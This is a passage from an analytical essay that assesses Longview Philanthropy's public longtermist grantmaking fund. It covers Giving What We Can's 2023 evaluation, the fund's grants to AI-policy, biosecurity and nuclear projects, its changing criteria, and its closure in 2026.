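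He could usually follow the theory of change too, and he had a very positive impression of how Longview weighed its findings. Its staff picked out the considerations that mattered most and explained why the case against a grant was weaker than the case for it. He also approved of ranking the candidates against each other rather than judging each on its own. But he saw only one grant that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then turned down. It is hard to judge a selection process from the grants it approved, and a single rejection is little evidence of how Longview tells a good project from an excellent one.

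Townsend accepted that the fund would often pay for projects that another funder would otherwise have supported. He therefore evaluated not just the fund's own grants but also Longview's other grantmaking and how well Longview coordinated with other funders. He argued that funding such a project can still be the best choice, for instance if Longview is better placed to support the grantee afterwards. He found references to cases where Longview and another funder had agreed to share a grant and set the amounts together, or had exchanged their reasoning. He was confident that Longview was in touch with other funders, but cautioned that he had not checked detailed examples.

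Some of Longview's investigations contained much more reasoning than others, and in at least one, Longview had hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Where there was less reasoning, Townsend could not tell whether Longview had thought less about the grant or had shared less with him. Larger grants mostly came with more reasoning, which is a sensible use of staff time.

A more serious weakness is that Longview checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Funders tend to renew grants that have gone well, so these checks probably miss many of the disappointing ones, and Longview may overestimate its judgement as a result. Regular check-ins with grantees would catch some failures, but they would not replace scoring the predictions.

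Longview had no fixed funding bar, unlike several other evaluators, including the Long-Term Future Fund. When Townsend raised this, Longview defended its informal ranking, partly because it would have to change a fixed bar whenever its reserves or the expected supply of good projects changed. It said it would reconsider if it began making many more grants, and Townsend came to think Longview might be right.

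His criticism of the public reports bears most directly on the promise made at the launch. In almost every internal file he could read, Longview had considered a grant's possible downsides or the case against it, but none of this reached donors. He blamed Giving What We Can for much of the omission because it had written the reports. He called the reports "somewhat limited in value" to donors who wanted to understand the thinking behind the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund published less information overall, but he found what it published more even-handed. He urged Longview to do better now that it was writing the reports.

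The omission was therefore a choice about what to publish. When Giving What We Can announced the evaluations, one reader asked whether the fund could share more of its reasoning without much extra work, given that Longview's process was already so solid.

### The comparison with the Long-Term Future Fund

Townsend wanted to tell donors which of the two funds would do more good with an extra dollar, and could not. The funds supported different kinds of work, and he had no common measure for comparing, say, a student's AI research with a nuclear policy workshop. He described the differences instead:

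| | Longtermism Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grant | Larger organisations, for specific projects or staff | Individuals and newer, smaller projects |
| Share going to AI | Lower | Higher |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Room to improve the process | Less | More |
| Money likely to displace other funders | More likely | Less likely |

The Long-Term Future Fund had struggled to keep up with a sharp rise in applications. Giving What We Can thought the fund needed to record more and better reasoning for its grants and to answer applicants faster.

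Townsend warned against concluding that the more careful fund was the better one to give to. A hurried grantmaker may do more good by backing people whom nobody else would fund than a careful one does by picking excellent projects that a foundation would have paid for anyway.

Townsend recommended both funds as "top-rated", partly because he did not know of a clearly better option. They were the only two funds in the field that Giving What We Can had evaluated. It had not yet looked at a similar fund run by Founders Pledge, and most of the other big grantmakers did not take donations from the public. In the question session, he told Hoeijmakers and colleagues' readers that where a cause had only one evaluator, Giving What We Can might recommend it without being particularly impressed by its work, so long as giving through it was the best option on some plausible view of the world. The "top-rated"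 label therefore did not mean that the evidence for the funds was as good as GiveWell's evidence on malaria nets.

Giving What We Can was about to open the Risks and Resilience Fund, a default option for donors who did not want to choose between funds. Until the next evaluation, it planned to split the new fund's money equally between the two funds Townsend had assessed. He had found no defensible reason to favour either, though he had not concluded that they were equally good, and he thought both could easily absorb the money.

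Giving What We Can kept closely to the equal split. Its *Risks and Resilience Fund* records that the first round, early in 2024, divided $111,248 and £15,807 in half. In 2025 the payments looked uneven for a while, because the Emerging Challenges Fund received its dollars in July, October and December, but EA Funds had to wait while it merged with another organisation. In December the Long-Term Future Fund received $376,775.23, exactly the sum of the Emerging Challenges Fund's three payments.

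Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) still applied the split to donations received before October 2026, almost three years after the review that supported it. That review had taken about ten researcher-days for each fund. Longview's staff had since grown, and at the start of 2026 it included six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can declined to extend the 2023 verdict to the successor, because that fund had new managers and a somewhat different remit.

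## Grants after the change of name, and the closure in 2026

Longview took over the public reporting in November 2023, when the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund made three more grants that December, totalling $170,000. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies the safety of AI systems, received $100,000. Blueprint Biosecurity received $50,000 for work on far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that may kill germs in the air without harming people. Researchers at Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute received $20,000 for work on bias in decisions about nuclear weapons.

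In 2024 the fund granted about $1.29 million, more than in all its earlier rounds combined. Longview Philanthropy listed the grants in a post introducing its annual report:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six European civil society organisations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
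| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Unofficial talks between the United States and China |

These grants all funded policy work, whereas in its first year the fund had also paid for technical research, such as SecureBio's trial of air sanitisation and the Harvard work on neural networks. The Council on Strategic Risks now received fourteen times as much as in its first grant, which had been the smallest of the fund's first nine.

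### The European grants

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and it takes effect in stages that should end in 2027. Part of it covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the European Commission published a code of practice to help the makers of such models comply while other bodies develop the technical standards. The six organisations were invited to help draft this code.

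Longview thought the grants suited the fund especially well, for three reasons. Advising the people who were implementing the law was important and easy to explain. The organisations needed money from a variety of sources to stay credibly independent of any single interest group. The fund could also pay quickly. Longview hoped the grants would be examples of its strategy for the fund, which was to move fast on clear opportunities that other philanthropists overlooked or were badly placed to support.

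A newcomer can follow the case for these grants. AI companies have a direct interest in the outcome and can afford to send staff to the long process of drafting the code, while a small charity may have to drop out if nobody pays for its time. But the grants reduce catastrophic risk only if the drafters accept some of the charities' proposals, companies then change what they do, and those changes matter for the most dangerous models. The code was meant to help companies until the standards were ready, so its lasting effect also depends on how much of it the standards keep.

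The Commission had published the code by September 2025. While it was still a draft, civil society organisations warned that the latest version did too little to protect fundamental rights and children, according to MLex's *EU's AI code doesn't protect fundamental rights, children, NGOs say*. Their criticism is weak evidence about the six grantees, who may have had other priorities. The code may also still be better than it would have been without its critics' involvement.

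Another pooled fund, the European AI Fund, also noticed the need and invited applications for work on implementing the AI Act. Its *Call for Proposals* covered time spent on the code's sub-committees. The call closed on 10 November 2024 and excluded work on hypothetical future AI risks, according to a notice on the listings site fundsforNGOs. The fund chose among 61 applications and made grants of up to €60,000, according to its *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart*. By comparison, Longview's six grants averaged about $122,000.

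A consumer group that needed a few months of staff time could therefore have looked for money elsewhere if it could wait, but a group concerned mainly with extreme risks could not have got money from this call. A donor would need to know which kind of group the six organisations were to judge how much the grants added, but Longview did not name them in its post.

The argument from speed is sound, but it has little to do with small donors. Longview could pay quickly because the money was already in the account, and a fund supported by a few wealthy donors would have paid just as quickly. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund, which began operating in December 2024, was also meant for urgent opportunities, so the public fund soon lost this advantage.

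### Many donors and one adviser

Longview had not said that any of the fund's first nine grantees would benefit from having many donors. The European grants are a good test of whether this helps, because a charity that comments on rules for AI companies loses credibility if those companies fund it, and may lose some if a single rich person does.

If such a charity needs $120,000 a year and 500 people each send it $240, none of them has any power over it. If one foundation sends the whole sum, the charity may hesitate to publish something the foundation would dislike. The Emerging Challenges Fund fell between these two cases. Hundreds of people supplied the money, but they did not choose the charity and could not withdraw their support from it alone. Longview could, by declining to renew the grant, so a charity that hoped for another $120,000 the next year had to satisfy that one adviser.

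The pooled money still protected charities from some kinds of pressure. No company or wealthy individual could threaten to withdraw it, and a charity accused of being a front for the industry could truthfully say the money came from many small donors. Longview also seems to have kept its richer clients out of these grants, since it marked the Pacific Forum project, but not the European ones, as partly funded by its partners.

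Longview itself, however, depended on a large funder. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* records about $4.0 million towards Longview's operating costs in December 2023 and a further $15.2 million in October 2024. The second sum is nearly twelve times what the Emerging Challenges Fund granted in 2024. These records do not show that Open Philanthropy had any say in the six grants, and a funder that pays an adviser's running costs has less control over a grant than one that picks the grantee. Still, an official in Brussels who wanted to know whose judgement lay behind a charity's income would learn more by asking who pays the grantmakers than by counting the donors. The grants made the charities less dependent on any one source of money, but did much less to free them from the small circle of funders and advisers who already shaped giving in this field.

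Longview Philanthropy reported $1.5 million from 2,171 donors for 2025. Giving What We Can reported that its Risks and Resilience Fund paid the Emerging Challenges Fund about $422,000 between March and October of that year, plus smaller sums in pounds and euros. If Longview's total includes these payments, more than a quarter of it came through a single fund. Giving What We Can's researchers chose to send that money to the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Longview then chose the charities that received it.

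### Results of the 2023 grants

In his 2023 evaluation, Townsend had asked Longview for more even-handed public reports. In its post on the 2024 grants, Longview Philanthropy gave a one-line result for each grant of 2023:

| Grantee | Grant | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | $220,000 | Automated AI evaluations |
| Harvard interpretability research | $110,000 | Investigated language models' beliefs and guardrails |
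| FAR.AI | $100,000 | Found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | Supplemented research funding on catastrophic biological risks |
| Carnegie Endowment | $52,000 | Revealed that escalation risks are highly uncertain |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000 | Catalysed Project AIR, a plan for far-UVC |
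| Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 | Protected nuclear decisions from bias |

Some of these are findings, but others only describe what the grantee did. The word "investigated" doesn't show whether the Harvard professors got any closer to the dashboard they had hoped to build. A donor would also want to know whether the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics filled the administrative post that the fund helped pay for, and whether its scientists then got more done. The statement that the grant supplemented the centre's funding doesn't show either, because it was true as soon as the money arrived.

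The claims about the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Brown and Oregon researchers are stronger than the evidence given with them. A $100,000 project built around one workshop might have influenced a discussion about the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, but "shaped" could mean that or much more. It is also hard to see how anyone could establish that $20,000 of research had already protected decisions about nuclear war.

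Carnegie's result is the most informative of the eight. It somewhat supports the doubt that experts can estimate the probability of a nuclear war with any precision. The finding may still be useful, because officials who are confident they can control an escalating war have reason to reconsider, but this is a different benefit from a ranking of the most dangerous paths.

Longview reports no disappointments in the eight lines. A funder that practises hits-based giving expects some of its grants to achieve little, so donors learn less from a list of successes than they would from one that included a few failures. Longview asks at every check-in whether a grant has done as well as it expected, and adding the answer would have improved most of the lines. For more detail, Longview referred readers to the annual report, which it said covered each project, its theory of change and the host organisation's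 track record, with updates on the 2023 grants. Longview did not mention the case against a grant or any predictions when it described the report.

On Longview's recommendation, its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or another of its partners had also given money to five of the eight projects, so the results are not due to the public fund alone. Where Longview advises both funders, it can decide how much each should give. A larger grant from small donors may then mean a smaller one from a major donor, or it may let the project grow. The list of results does not give the size of the other contributions.

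### The 2025 grants and the new criteria

In November 2025 Longview announced that the fund had made six grants that year. Some funded policy work in the United States and Europe, including talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and training for people seeking government posts. The others funded research on what AI systems can do, whether they could make biological misuse easier, and the wider effects of rapid progress in AI. Longview left the names and amounts for its 2025 annual report. If the fund spent the whole $1.5 million, the average grant was about $250,000, twice the previous year's average.

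Every subject on this list involved AI, and nuclear and biological risks appeared only where they overlapped with it. Longview may have concluded that AI now had the lasting lead in cost-effectiveness that would justify no longer dividing the money among causes. It did not say so in the announcement, where it described the fund as focused on catastrophic risks from emerging technology "such as AI".

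The criteria had also changed. Early in 2024, in a statement that Giving What We Can published about one of its own grant rounds, Longview joined legibility and the benefit of having many donors with "and/or". In its later post on the 2024 grants, Longview treated them as two separate tests, added to its usual standards. It wrote that it preferred projects that passed both, but also that grantees "must" pass the first. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page likewise stated only a preference for projects that passed both tests, but used the same "must" in the first test, directly below.

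In 2025 Longview Philanthropy stated its two tests more clearly. Every grantee had to have a compelling, transparent and public case for how its work would have an impact. Grantees passed the second test, needing many donors, "often, though not always", and a project that was hard to explain could no longer qualify on that basis alone. The word "public" was new, and it ruled out work whose purpose had to stay confidential.

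The first test became easier to pass in one respect. Until early 2024, it required a case for a grantee's *cost-effectiveness* that most donors would understand. Later versions required only a case for its *impact* that would appeal to a range of donors. It is fairly easy to explain how a charity that took part in drafting the EU's rules could make them safer, but much harder to show that $733,000 did more good there than it would have elsewhere. Longview still considered cost-effectiveness when it investigated grants, but no longer required a transparent case for cost-effectiveness to use the public fund.

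### The private alternative

By then, people with more than $100,000 to give could also use Longview's Frontier AI Fund, Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, or Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Longview can use these private funds for confidential work and for long shots. The Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, three times as many as the public fund did in 2025. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, people considering a gift of more than $100,000 may ask for the report on those grants.

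This arrangement raised again the question Sempere had asked at the launch, whether the best opportunities were legible enough for the fund to support. Longview now had a separate place for opportunities that were not legible enough, but small donors could not use it. Donors who wanted to know where their money went might reasonably accept that. But small donors who fully shared Longview's enthusiasm for long shots had to give to the Longview fund least suited to them.

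Longview also described its public and private funds in similar ways. When it launched the Frontier AI Fund, it told wealthy donors that they could support projects that the largest funders were unlikely to fund in full, and that filling such gaps could make a donation several times more valuable. It had described the Emerging Challenges Fund as a way to fill gaps that other donors could not or would not fill.

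All the comments under Longview's November 2025 advertisement for the Emerging Challenges Fund concerned its private funds. Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but doubted that the Digital Sentience Fund would support the right work. The Digital Sentience Fund's manager, Zach Freitas-Groff, whom Longview also listed as a manager of the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2026, replied by ranking his goals and roughly breaking down the money, with about half for building up the field and 40 per cent for research. Stein-Perlman was somewhat reassured and named the points on which he still disagreed. Readers of this public exchange about a private fund learned how a Longview grantmaker weighs priorities and what a critic thinks he has got wrong, which is close to what Townsend had wanted for the public fund.

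### The closure

Longview Philanthropy announced in 2026 that it was closing the Emerging Challenges Fund. It said that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention to run well, and that Longview's comparative advantage was in advising major donors. It called the decision difficult and said it was proud of the fund's work. It did not cite a lack of good projects or weak results.

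More than 2,000 people had given to the fund since 2022. Its published grants up to the end of 2024 come to about $2.2 million, and it had granted $3.5 million by the time the notice went out, so it made well over a third of its grants by value in its last year and a half or so. The fund was growing, but it remained a small part of Longview's work. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, and the public fund's $1.5 million was equal to about 3 per cent of that. One wealthy client could give as much without needing a public report or a grantee whose case would appeal to thousands of strangers. Longview has since moved further towards such clients. In *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, it offers individual advice to people who give over $1 million a year.

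Donations in progress could still be included in the final grant round if they reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026. Longview planned that round for late 2026 and promised a final report before the end of the year. On 21 November, the notice on the fund's page still listed the report as forthcoming.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in the same year, and its managers also thought they had better uses for their time. By then, other funders had set up large programmes for the kind of small AI safety grant the fund specialised in. Some of the grants the managers most wanted to make were also legally complicated for the fund's host organisation. The managers planned to oversee the spending of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round in which each funder chooses whose rankings of projects to follow. The rest would help to start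 the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

### What Giving What We Can did next

The closures left the Risks and Resilience Fund without either of the funds it had relied on since 2023. Giving What We Can decided that donations received before October 2026 would still go to the two closing funds for their final rounds. If the Long-Term Future Fund's managers pass on a quarter of their share along with the rest of their balance, about an eighth of those donations will reach the Transformative AI Fund, even though Giving What We Can says it cannot yet rely on that fund.

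Giving What We Can needed new evaluations to allocate later donations. It approached eight possible evaluators in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready to be evaluated. Giving What We Can aims to have the results by December. If they are good, it will recommend the fund and probably give it only part of the donations received from October to December, because many donors also want to reduce other risks. It will hold the rest until it finishes a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. EA Funds has already put forward the Transformative AI Fund for that set.

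Townsend wrote in the 2023 evaluation that Giving What We Can aimed to examine Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund the following year. In 2026, Giving What We Can still listed that fund, along with the Transformative AI Fund and the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, among those it offered on its platform but had not evaluated.

Longview referred its former donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but told them that it had not evaluated that fund in depth and that some of that fund's money had gone to the Emerging Challenges Fund. A donor who followed this advice after September 2026 might have to wait until the spring of 2027 for most of the gift to reach a charity. Giving What We Can preferred the delay to a less informed choice. If it finds no fund it can rely on in the 2027 evaluations, its own researchers expect to pick the projects in consultation with experts.
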